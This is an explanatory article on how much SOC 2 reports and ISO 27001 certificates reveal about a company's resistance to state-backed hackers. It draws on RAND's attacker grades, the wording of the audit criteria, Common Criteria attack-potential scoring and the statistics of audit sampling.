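# Commercial security certifications and resistance to state attackers

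## What the certifications are and what a state attacker can do

Companies that store or process data for other firms usually have to show those firms that they protect it, often with a document from an outside auditor. The two best-known such documents are the SOC 2 report, which contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, and the ISO 27001 certificate, which records a certification body's finding that an organisation manages information security as an international standard requires. A control is any rule, process or technical measure meant to reduce a security risk, such as a quarterly review of who has access to a database or a lock on the server room.

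Both documents exist mainly so that one business can trust another with its data. Companies show them more often than any other security evidence, so outsiders with other concerns see them too. One such concern is an attack by a state attacker, a hacking group that a government runs, directs or backs. How much the documents help with this concern depends on what auditors do before issuing them and on what state attackers can do.

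### SOC 2 reports

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations that dates from 2011 and follows the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A SOC 2 examination covers the systems a company uses to serve its customers. The auditor judges the controls over those systems against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report may cover anywhere from one category to all five.

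Only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign the report. Salespeople like to speak of "SOC 2 certification", but the AICPA objects to the phrase. Its vice president Amy Pawlicki, interviewed for the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, stressed that SOC 2 "is not a certification". It is an examination that ends in a CPA's opinion, and she said its level of assurance is comparable to that of a financial statement audit. In such an audit, the auditor judges whether a company's accounts are fairly stated, not whether the company is a sound investment.

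The auditor's opinion is part of a long document that also includes the company's description of its system and a written assertion by management that the description is accurate and the controls work, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). The auditor's report gives an opinion on those same matters and, in the fuller type of report, lists the tests and their results. The examination generally concerns the system behind a particular service, so much of the company may be outside its scope (the systems, sites, staff and services that the audit covers). A company can also hold a SOC 2 report in which the auditor found faults. In that case, the auditor records the failed tests and, if they are serious enough, qualifies the opinion. The fact that a company "has a SOC 2" therefore shows that an examination took place,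 but reveals little about the results.

Reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls, as designed on a given date, would work if people carried them out. A Type 2 report also covers what auditors call operating effectiveness, which means that a control was carried out as described during a period. A control can meet that standard even if no attacker tried to get past it during the period.

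A Type 2 report usually covers 6 to 12 months, though *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide from the audit firm Wolf & Company, gives 6 to 18 months. The AICPA sets no precise minimum, according to *What are a few of the most common misconceptions about SOC 2* from Schneider Downs, another audit firm, so a one-month report is possible in theory but hard to get from a reputable firm. The travel company ATPI's Type 2 report (2025) covers three months, from 1 December 2024 to 28 February 2025.

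Most outsiders never see these details. According to the Department of Labor comparison, a SOC 2 report is intended for customers, prospective customers, business partners, and regulators who know the system well enough to interpret it. The SOC 3 report is for everyone else. It covers the same subjects in less detail, so companies may distribute it freely, as the AICPA's *SOC 3* page explains. According to an article in the Journal of Accountancy, a SOC 3 report contains management's assertion that its controls were effective, a short description of the system, and the CPA's report. It omits the tests and their results, which are most of what a security specialist would want to read.

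### ISO 27001 certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is published by two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. ISO does not certify anyone. Certification bodies audit an organisation and issue the certificate if it meets the standard. They have their own rules to follow, including ISO/IEC 27006-1, which ISO (2024) presents as a safeguard of auditors' competence and impartiality. An accreditation body, usually the national one, can check that a certification body follows such rules. Accreditation is voluntary, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, so a careful reader checks a certificate for the accreditor's name as well as the certifier's.

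The auditor examines an information security management system. This is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them, and check that people follow those controls.

Tamura, a manager at Schellman, a firm that carries out these audits, describes the three-year certification cycle in *A Breakdown of the ISO 27001 Certification Process* (2025). The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditor mostly reads documents to check whether the management system is complete on paper and ready for stage 2. In stage 2 the auditor examines whether the system works in practice, covering the standard's main clauses and the controls that the organisation has declared applicable to itself from a list in an annex to the standard.

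Where practice falls short, the auditor records a "nonconformity". The organisation must produce a plan and correct the fault before it gets the certificate. If the nonconformity is major, it must also show evidence of a lasting remedy by then; if it is minor, the auditor looks at the remedy a year later. In each of the next two years, the auditor returns for a surveillance audit, which covers the main clauses but only a sample of the annex controls. Before the three years are up, a full audit starts the cycle over.

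A certificate records that an organisation passed its audit, and it is valid until a stated date. A certifier who finds a major fault withholds the certificate until the organisation has dealt with the fault. A SOC 2 report covers a past date or period, and a CPA who finds a serious fault can still issue the report, describing the fault in it. The certificate is easier to check, but the report is far more informative for those allowed to read it.

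Several other schemes are similar. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security requirements that the card networks impose on businesses handling payment card data. HITRUST, a US organisation that began in health care, certifies organisations against its own catalogue of controls. South Korea's ISMS-P is a government-run certification of how organisations manage information security and personal data. Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed scheme based on five basic technical controls against common internet attacks. At its lower tier, a certifier reviews the applicant's self-assessment. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the management-system approach to how an organisation develops or uses AI, and protection against theft is only a small part of it.

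### Why companies obtain them

Companies get SOC 2 reports mostly because customers ask for them. Pierce (2026), an experienced auditor, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that SOC 2 is the report buyers request from most online software companies, data centres and managed service providers during the sales process, often at the end of a security questionnaire. Pawlicki called it a "market imperative" for companies that handle other firms' data. Many clients want the report to meet a contract term, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. These sources all come from the profession that sells the reports, which has an interest in describing demand as strong but little reason to advertise that clients want the reports just to satisfy a contract.

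Certification makes sense for purchasing departments because one audit spares hundreds of customers from inspecting the same supplier. But if nearly every firm that sells to large businesses must be certified, others may learn little from a firm's certification beyond the fact that it sells to large businesses.

### Grading the attacker

A claim that a company can withstand attack means little until someone specifies the attacker, who could be a bored teenager or an intelligence service. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, drew up a scale for doing this in a report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The scale has five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and applies them to individual operations because the same group may put far more into one target than the next. *Securing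 AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on AI companies' research secrets, reprints the definitions in full.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
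| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders already have access | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
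| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

State attackers belong mainly in the bottom two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The grades are cumulative, so an OC5 team can do everything an OC1 amateur can.

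RAND matches each grade of attacker with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, one at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading state institutions. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

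RAND also lists what it considers roughly the minimum measures for each level. SL2 consists mainly of industry best practice, applied everywhere. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and two independent layers of defence. SL4 calls for four layers and for hardware protection at critical points, where RAND believes software assurances can no longer be trusted. SL5 calls for eight layers and, except for production use, keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for purpose-built facilities at that level, though with limited connectivity and fixed software. RAND's overviews of the five levels refer to several outside standards, such as the US government's FedRAMP High baseline for cloud services at SL4, but not to SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

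RAND's security levels are based on expert judgement, not measurement. The about thirty specialists RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale does provide a shared vocabulary for discussing the upper levels.

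### What states have that criminals mostly lack

Money and staff are part of a state attacker's advantage. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It also cites 2023 testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, though this is one government's claim about a rival. State attackers also have several advantages of a different kind.

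One resource a state attacker can have is a stock of "zero-days", software flaws that neither the software's maker nor the security community has found or fixed. No update exists for a zero-day, so even a company that installs every update on the day of release remains exposed. Finding one in widely used software is expensive, but a state can then use it against many targets at little extra cost. RAND's experts disagreed a good deal about the extent to which any attacker has zero-days at scale.

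States can also be more patient than criminal groups, which have to make money. An intelligence service may stay inside a network for years, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders do so before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any count of known breaches will therefore miss state operations more often than criminal ones.

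OC3 already includes disgruntled employees, but an intelligence service can create an insider by bribing or extorting an employee, or by getting its own candidate hired. It can also get in through suppliers, using the equipment a company buys, the outside code it builds on, or the vendors that hold its information. Criminals use some of these routes too. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible at every grade, and tampering with hardware as much harder for OC1 and OC2.

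States have legal powers that criminals cannot buy. State operations may have legal cover and can intercept communications infrastructure. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, but warns that firms will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically.

### What a certificate would have to show

Audits of ordinary controls have some bearing on state attackers, because states use ordinary methods too. A stolen password is cheaper than a zero-day, and a company that removes old accounts and installs updates blocks some methods of attack for everyone. But RAND observes that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and an attacker with a hundred staff and a year can keep looking for the gap.

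The likelihood ratio gives a way to weigh the two considerations. It is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. In an invented example, 5 per cent of companies would withstand a state attacker, 95 per cent of those companies hold a certificate, and 90 per cent of the others do too. The ratio is about 1.06, so learning that a company is certified raises the probability that it would withstand the attack from 5 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the others held a certificate, the ratio would be 9.5 and the probability would rise to about 33 per cent.

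This calculation is the same whether the audit improved the company's security or careful companies are simply more likely to seek audits. In either case, an outsider learns something from a certificate, provided that certificates are more common among companies that would defeat an OC4 or OC5 operation than among otherwise similar companies that would not. How much the outsider learns depends on how much more common they are.

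## What the standards ask an auditor to conclude

If security audits required what it takes to withstand a state attacker, companies that can withstand one would be more likely than others to hold certificates. What an audit requires depends first on the text the auditor works from, which is the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 and the standard itself for ISO 27001. Both let the company under audit determine much of what it is judged against, because the company decides which systems the auditor examines and which risks to accept.

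### Criteria that depend on the company's promises

Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, counts 61 criteria, 33 of which concern security and apply to every report. Each criterion is a sentence or two long and has a list of "points of focus", which describe features that suitable controls might have. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, a guide from the audit firm Linford & Company, puts the number of points of focus at almost 300.

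Most of the technical detail, such as encryption, network segmentation and vulnerability scans, is in the points of focus. An auditor can reach a clean opinion without checking each one, because paragraph .04 of the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) provides that using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". Management may adapt a point to its own circumstances or replace it. As Colby explains, the document does not define which controls a company must have. The company names its own, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria.

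Many criteria also contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". Under paragraph .14, the objectives in a SOC 2 examination are the company's commitments to its customers and its system requirements. Commitments are what management has told customers about how the system will perform, generally in contracts, service level agreements or public statements. System requirements specify how the system must function for the company to keep those commitments and follow the relevant laws and industry guidelines.

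The AICPA illustrates the effect with criterion CC6.4, which requires a company to restrict physical access to data centres, backup stores and other sensitive places to authorised people, "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, paragraph .16 replaces those last words with the company's commitments and system requirements. Paragraph .17 limits the criterion to controls that matter for the chosen categories and the systems in scope.

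If a company has promised customers "industry-standard safeguards", the auditor therefore judges its locks and access lists against roughly that standard. A valuable asset about which the company has promised customers nothing may fall outside the objectives altogether, and this could be true of model weights. Even for assets the objectives cover, the AICPA aims for "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee.

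### Who the intruder is in CC6.1, CC6.6 and CC7.2

If the criteria anywhere specified how strong an attacker the controls must stop, it would be in the ones on access and monitoring.

CC6.1 requires a company to use access controls in its software, infrastructure and architecture to guard protected information against "security events". It does not specify who might cause such an event or what resources they might have. One of its points of focus covers encrypting stored data, but only where the company's own risk assessment makes encryption appropriate.

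CC6.6 comes closer to describing an attacker. It concerns "threats from sources outside its system boundaries", which could mean an amateur hacker or an intelligence service. The points of focus include firewalls, intrusion detection and extra credentials for people who connect from outside.

CC7.2, which covers monitoring, is the most relevant of the three to a patient intruder. The company must watch its systems for anomalies that suggest "malicious acts, natural disasters, and errors" and work out which are security events. One point of focus names anomalies that could come from stolen credentials, staff who exceed their authority, compromised outside parties and unauthorised hardware. State attackers use all of these routes. But a company can satisfy CC7.2 by running detection tools and analysing what they flag, and the text doesn't specify how subtle an anomaly the tools must detect.

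This wording comes from the March 2020 edition. The AICPA revised the document in 2022, but EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the revision changed only the points of focus and the accompanying guidance, not the criteria. Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*, a software vendor's documentation for the 2022 edition, gives CC6.1, CC6.6 and CC7.2 in the same words as the 2020 text.

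The SOC 2 points of focus did change. *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide*, from the audit firm BDO, lists a point under CC6.6 among the notable updates, and EY describes new or modified points on software patches and on recovering devices such as laptops. Drata, which sells compliance software, cites multi-factor authentication as an example from the new access guidance. These changes give an auditor more to ask about, but none of those the three firms describe distinguishes attackers by capability.

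In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of a larger rewrite, which would cut the 61 criteria to 50 and renumber the access criteria, so that CC6 becomes CC5. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If the AICPA adopts the draft, it would apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027. According to Fitzgerald, whose employer Secureframe also sells compliance software, the draft adds points of focus on attacks against AI systems, such as prompt manipulation and the poisoning of training data. A hobbyist or a government could use either of these methods, and Fitzgerald mentions no change that would specify the attacker's strength.

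### A control that passes and an intruder who gets in

Suppose a company keeps customer records in a database that staff reach through a web console. Staff sign in with a password and a one-time code from a phone app, and the console admits only people on a list that managers review every quarter. The auditor reads the console's settings, compares the list with personnel records, looks for evidence that the reviews took place, and perhaps watches a sign-in fail without the code. This is good evidence for CC6.1, because these controls restrict access and establish who users are before letting them in.

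The control also protects against carelessness. A curious employee who is not on the list cannot open the console. If another employee reused their password on a shopping site that later leaked it, a stranger who finds the password still lacks the code.

Suppose an intruder has put malicious software on the laptop of someone on the list. When that person signs in, the console's server gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that the browser sends with every later request so that the employee stays signed in. The malicious software copies the token. Until the token expires, the server treats anyone who presents it as the employee, so the intruder copies the database without supplying a password or a code. An auditor who tests the control will correctly find that it operated effectively, because the sign-in log for that day shows one employee signing in with a correct password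 and a valid code.

The company can make this harder by tying the token to the laptop's hardware, letting it expire after a few minutes, or demanding a fresh code before any large download. Drata's other example from the 2022 guidance, "zero trust" design, takes a similar approach, with the system checking the user and the device repeatedly instead of trusting whoever is already inside. A company can use all of these measures to meet CC6.1, but CC6.1 doesn't require any of them.

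Monitoring under CC7.2 offers a second chance to detect a stolen session token, since its sudden use from a new internet address is the kind of anomaly the criterion covers. The theft is much harder to notice if the intruder routes traffic through the employee's own laptop. Stealing a session requires no zero-day or government budget, so attackers well below the state level on RAND's scale can exploit this gap.

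### Risk and the choice of controls under ISO 27001

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 requires an organisation to make a series of decisions using a defined method, and the auditor checks that the organisation made those decisions and acts on them.

Clause 4.3 requires the organisation to set the scope of its management system, considering its circumstances, the requirements of interested parties, and where its work depends on other organisations. The scope can still be narrow, because under ISO's definition a management system may cover only identified functions or sections of an organisation.

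Under clause 6.1.2, the organisation then sets its criteria for accepting risk. For example, a hypothetical company scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, multiplies the two scores, and accepts anything below 10. It gives theft by a state attacker a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, for a product of 5, so it accepts the risk and does nothing more about it. A second company that uses the same method but scores the likelihood at 4 gets a product of 20 and has to act.

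Both companies can be certified. The standard requires the method to give consistent, valid and comparable results, and a good auditor may well query a likelihood of 1 at a company that is an obvious target for spies. But the standard sets no limit on the risk an organisation may accept. ISO's list of ways to treat a risk includes "retaining the risk by informed choice", and clause 6.1.3 requires the risk owners to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

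The organisation chooses the controls it needs based on its risks, then compares them with Annex A of the standard, a list of 93 controls (37 organisational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological), to check that it has overlooked nothing necessary. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reason for each and whether the organisation has implemented it. The statement must also give a reason for every Annex A control left out. A firm that writes no software can reasonably exclude secure coding, for example, but an auditor would probably challenge that exclusion at a software company.

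The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the controls in the Statement of Applicability follow from the risk assessment and whether staff carry them out. These checks do not establish whether the controls would stop any particular attacker, and ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

### Where penetration testing comes in

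In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its systems as an intruder would. This would be the obvious way for an audit to measure resistance to attack.

The Trust Services Criteria mention penetration testing under CC4.1, which requires a company to carry out ongoing or separate evaluations of whether its controls are "present and functioning". A point of focus under that criterion gives penetration testing as one example of an evaluation, alongside internal audits and independent certifications such as ISO's. Under paragraph .04, the auditor need not check each point of focus individually. Openlane's documentation for the 2022 edition has the same wording for CC4.1.

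The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC 2 Reports and Penetration Tests* says that a company can complete a SOC 2 report without a penetration test, though it strongly advises having one. It also says that a penetration test is the most common last requirement before a large customer signs. Many companies with a SOC 2 report therefore probably commission tests, but often because a customer insisted.

ISO 27001 is similar in that its controls on vulnerabilities and security testing do not mention penetration tests. Control 8.8 in Annex A requires an organisation to obtain information about technical vulnerabilities, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures. Control 8.29 requires security testing while software is being developed and before it is accepted. ISO/IEC 27002, the companion guidance, does recommend penetration tests, but organisations are certified against 27001. In practice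 auditors often expect a test report because it is a convenient way for an organisation to show that it has evaluated its exposure, but regular vulnerability scans with prompt fixes can serve instead.

The testers' time and permissions also limit what a test can show. Two people working for two weeks are roughly in the range of RAND's OC2. An OC4 operation is far larger and longer, and can include bribing an employee, which few test contracts would permit.

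### Scope, suppliers and customers

A SOC 2 examination generally covers the system behind a service, but an intruder can start anywhere in the company, such as an office email account or the network of a small, recently acquired firm. If these are outside the scope, the auditor has no reason to examine them, even though they may connect to the system that the auditor did examine.

Most online services also run on other companies' equipment. The AICPA calls such a supplier a subservice organisation, and according to the Department of Labor comparison, management can treat it in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the company's description of its system includes the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor examines them too. Under the carve-out method, the description omits those controls, and the report lists the ones the company assumes the supplier has in place. A reader who wants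 evidence for them must obtain the supplier's own report, which may cover different months and carve out further suppliers.

Customers are responsible for some controls. A file-sharing service may assume that each customer removes the accounts of people who leave. The service's auditor does not test whether customers do this, and the opinion holds only if they do. These arrangements are common enough that the AICPA's guide includes a model report combining them, the *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

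Carving out a supplier is often sensible, because a large cloud provider cannot let every customer's auditor inspect its buildings, and its own auditor will know them better. But state attackers do reach their targets through suppliers, and a carve-out splits the evidence about that route among several reports, so one reader may never see it all.

The AICPA's broader examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, avoids much of this. Any organisation can commission one. According to the Department of Labor comparison, it generally covers the whole organisation's cybersecurity risk management programme, although management may narrow it to a unit or a system. The description must address every control in the programme, including those that outside parties carry out, so the carve-out method is not available. Unlike a SOC 2 report, the resulting report is suitable for general use, for example by investors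 and analysts.

For an outsider worried about theft from anywhere in a company, this is a better match than SOC 2, but it has two weaknesses. The standard report includes the practitioner's opinion but, unlike a Type 2 SOC 2 report, doesn't describe the tests and their results. Management also still sets the objectives. The AICPA gives the examples of a telecommunications company, which may make the reliability of critical infrastructure an objective, and an online dating company, which is likely to care most about its customers' personal information. Either company could make resistance to state attackers an objective, but isn't required to.

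### Exceptions under a clean opinion

Auditors call a failed test of a control an exception. In an example from Openlane, an auditor asks for ten user access forms and finds that the chief information officer signed only nine. According to Openlane, the access criteria produce more such deficiencies than any others.

An auditor can find exceptions and still give a clean, or "unqualified", opinion. *Common SOC 2 Audit Exceptions and How to Avoid Them*, by the audit firm CertPro, calls this the most common outcome for reports with minor exceptions. The auditor weighs the nature, frequency and potential impact of the exceptions, and a few don't necessarily mean that the company failed a criterion. If the exceptions do keep the company from meeting a criterion, Schellman explains, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, or an adverse one if they are serious and pervasive enough.

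Schellman also says that companies avoid this outcome by using several layers of controls, so that they still meet the goal when one process fails. This improves security too, because an account that nobody properly approved may still need a one-time code to sign in. The layers help less if the same attack gets past all of them. In the stolen session example, the approval form, the password and the code all protect sign-in, but the intruder uses a session that is already signed in.

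An exception that an auditor can accept may also be useful to an attacker. If nine accounts out of ten have signed forms, that may be enough to support an opinion about the system as a whole, but the tenth account may be worth finding for an attacker with a year to look.

### A standard that does grade the attacker

Common Criteria has set a level of attacker in its certifications for decades. It is an international scheme, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. (It is unrelated to the "CC" in SOC 2's numbering.) A laboratory looks for weaknesses in the product, tries to exploit them, and calculates the "attack potential" that each attack would require. The scheme's manual for evaluators, the Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation, has a points table for this calculation. In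 version 3.1, the ends of each scale are as follows.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Critical, closely held: 11 |
| Opportunity to reach the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

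The evaluator adds up the points for each attack. An attack that scores below 10 is within reach of an attacker with Basic potential. A score of 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic potential, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High. For example, an attack that needs a month (4 points), an expert (6), only public information (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4) scores 15, so it requires Moderate potential. A product open to this attack could still pass an evaluation against Enhanced-Basic attackers but would fail one against Moderate attackers. The published certification includes the level of the vulnerability analysis, so a buyer can look up which kind of attacker the laboratory considered.

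Even the top level does not require a product to resist a serious state operation. An attack that takes more than six months and needs experts in several fields scores 27 on those two factors alone, which puts it beyond High. A product can therefore pass the most demanding analysis while still being vulnerable to such an attack, and RAND's OC4 teams have the time and people to carry one out.

Common Criteria could not simply replace a SOC 2 report either. A laboratory evaluates one product in a defined configuration, which makes it easier to grade attackers. A company has thousands of products, set up in its own way and run by people whom an intelligence service can bribe. A certified firewall gives little protection against an attacker who has its administrator's password.

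### Writing a state attacker into the company's own risk assessment

Defenders of the commercial standards can fairly reply that the standards are flexible by design, as the AICPA says of its own criteria. The same text has to serve a payroll processor and a defence contractor's data host. Requiring protection against OC4 attackers would make the payroll processor pay for security it does not need, while requiring it only against OC2 would make the data host's certificate mean too little. They therefore think each company should define the attacker in its own risk assessment, because it knows best who wants its data.

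Under ISO 27001, a company could list theft by a state attacker as a risk, score its likelihood honestly and set its risk acceptance criteria so that it must act. Control 5.7 in Annex A, which covers collecting and analysing information about threats, would help it estimate the likelihood. The auditor would then expect controls that address the risk. A company could similarly consider state attackers under SOC 2's CC3.2, the criterion on identifying and analysing risks, whose points of focus cover malicious threats and their likelihood. EY notes that the 2022 revision made these points more detailed and added the risk that remains after controls.

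In SOC 2, the company could go further and promise its customers that the service is built to withstand an OC4 operation. The promise would become one of "the entity's objectives", so CC6.1 and CC6.6, which don't specify an attacker, would be applied with that one in mind. But the auditor would then need a way to judge whether the controls were good enough to keep the promise. RAND's own experts disagreed about what its higher levels require, so there is no settled test to use. The promise would also create legal risk, since a successful attack could put the company in breach of contract.

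An outsider could not learn of such a decision from an ISO 27001 certificate, which gives the scope in a sentence or so and usually the version number of the Statement of Applicability. The company keeps its risk assessment private. Even someone who obtained the Statement would see only a list of controls and reasons, which might not mention the attackers that prompted them. The two companies that scored state theft at 5 and at 20 might hold certificates with identical wording.

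A customer with the full SOC 2 report is better placed. For periods ending after 15 December 2018, the company's description of its system must disclose its principal commitments, system requirements and system incidents (Plante Moran, *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports*, 2019). According to EY, the 2022 guidance calls for enough detail about those commitments and covers disclosure of the risk assessment process and specific risks. A promise to withstand state attackers should therefore appear in the report alongside the auditor's tests, though an entry in an internal risk register may not. The company has some freedom in how it presents this information, because the AICPA's guide prescribes no format for the description (Moss Adams, *Demystify SOC 2*, 2023). The rules on the description may also change, since the AICPA is seeking comments on a proposed revision (O'Bannon, *AICPA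 Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

Even if the customer finds "nation-state actors" in a list of risks, the company may have accepted that risk rather than reduced it, since the points of focus under CC3.2 allow either. The customer still has to look for controls that address the risk and for what the auditor did to test them. Someone who knows only that the company "has a SOC 2" can't check any of this, and so can't distinguish a company that spent millions on stopping state attackers from one that accepted the risk in a single line.

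## How much an audit examines

Once a company has chosen its controls, the auditor checks whether staff carry them out. Staff at a busy company may carry out the same control thousands of times a year, so the auditor usually examines a few dozen of those occasions and draws a conclusion about the rest. This is a reasonable way to learn whether a company is generally careful, but it is likely to miss a single weak point.

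### How auditors test a control

Suppose a manager must approve every change to an employee's access rights. For an auditor, inquiry means asking staff how they handle such changes, and observation means watching an administrator process one. Inspection means reading the records, such as the approval on each request. Reperformance means repeating the control, for example by comparing the accounts on a system with the staff list to see whether the managers' review missed anything.

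People can describe a procedure they seldom follow, and most will follow it while an auditor watches. The audit firm Linford & Co. says inquiry alone is not enough to test every control. Records are more useful because they cover the days when the auditor was absent.

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the Big Four accounting firms and two others about their financial audits. The firms said they often sample when they inspect or reperform manual controls, but less often when a control is automated. A computer set to require a one-time code does so every time until someone changes the setting, so the auditor may need to check the setting only once or twice.

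### Drawing the sample from the company's list

To draw a sample, an auditor needs a list of every occasion on which the control should have operated, and the company supplies it. For a weekly control, the list is just the weeks of the year. Other controls operate only when something happens, such as an employee leaving, and Moschella's *SOC 2 Challenges* explains that the source of the list then matters. If the company takes its list of leavers from the tickets that tell the IT team to close accounts, the list omits anyone for whom nobody wrote a ticket, and their accounts are the most likely to have stayed open. A list from the payroll system would include these people.

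Auditors have to check that a client's list is complete. A report that stops on 31 October, for example, leaves out the last two months of the year. Moschella, who works for an audit firm, describes asking for a screenshot of the settings that produced a report, or watching the client run it.

A list of access changes is among the hardest to produce. Many systems, including Microsoft's widely used Active Directory, cannot list a year's changes by themselves. Some companies add a logging tool, while others save a weekly report of everyone's access and compare the reports to find changes. Comparing weekly reports might miss access that someone grants on a Tuesday and removes that Thursday.

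The auditor picks items from the list with a random number generator, at fixed intervals, or "haphazardly", which means without a system but also without deliberate bias. In its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which covers financial audits by seven large firms, the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, reports that some teams recorded haphazard selections as random. This matters because the usual calculations assume random selection.

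### The sample sizes that firms use

For a list of 250 or more items, Linford & Co starts with a sample of 25 if it expects no failures. In its example, the auditor samples 25 of a company's 389 employees to test whether all employees attended security training. If one of the 25 did not, the auditor widens the sample to 40, and after a second failure to 60. After a third, the auditor concludes that the control is not operating effectively. For a monthly control, the firm tests three months, and a single failure fails the control.

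*Understanding Your SOC 1 Report* (Kirkpatrick, 2018) gives a simpler rule for SOC 1 examinations, which cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. Kirkpatrick's firm generally tests a tenth of the items on the list, but never fewer than 3 or more than 30.

Financial auditors use similar numbers. The seven firms the FRC reviewed test 10 to 60 items for a control that operates several times a day, 2 to 4 for a monthly control and 1 to 3 for a quarterly one. Most of them base their methods on the AICPA's *Audit Sampling Audit Guide*, and Linford & Co follows it too. For a quarterly control, such as a review of who has access to a database, the guide suggests testing two of the year's four reviews. If managers skipped one, the auditor has an even chance of not noticing.

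### What a clean sample establishes

Auditors call each failure to carry out a control as described a deviation. Suppose that a share p of the items on a long list are deviations. The chance that one randomly chosen item is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n items are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor accepts a small risk α, usually 5 or 10 per cent, of being misled by a clean sample. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and solving for p gives the upper limit on the deviation rate:

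p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If an auditor tests 25 items and finds no deviations, the upper limit on the deviation rate is 8.8 per cent at 90 per cent confidence and 11.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The AICPA's tables, which McGraw Hill reprints, have the same figures. So if managers approved all 25 access changes in a sample, the auditor can be 90 per cent confident that no more than 8.8 per cent of all changes were unapproved. For a list of 10,000 changes, that means up to 880.

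The formula also explains the range of 22 to 59 items that Christensen and colleagues calculated from the large firms' policies. An auditor needs 22 clean items to keep the limit within 10 per cent at a 10 per cent risk, and 59 to keep it within 5 per cent at a 5 per cent risk. Linford & Co's widening samples follow the same logic, keeping the limit below 10 per cent at each step. The AICPA's table for a 10 per cent risk gives a limit of 9.4 per cent for 40 items with one deviation and 8.7 per cent for 60 with two.

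A bad control is more likely to pass if the auditor can widen the sample. If managers fail to approve one change in ten, a single sample of 25 changes will include no unapproved ones about 7 per cent of the time. If the auditor can widen the sample twice, the control passes about 12 per cent of the time.

Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 changes are improper. The deviation rate is 0.1 per cent, far below any limit in the firms' policies. A random sample of 25 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to check about 2,600 changes.

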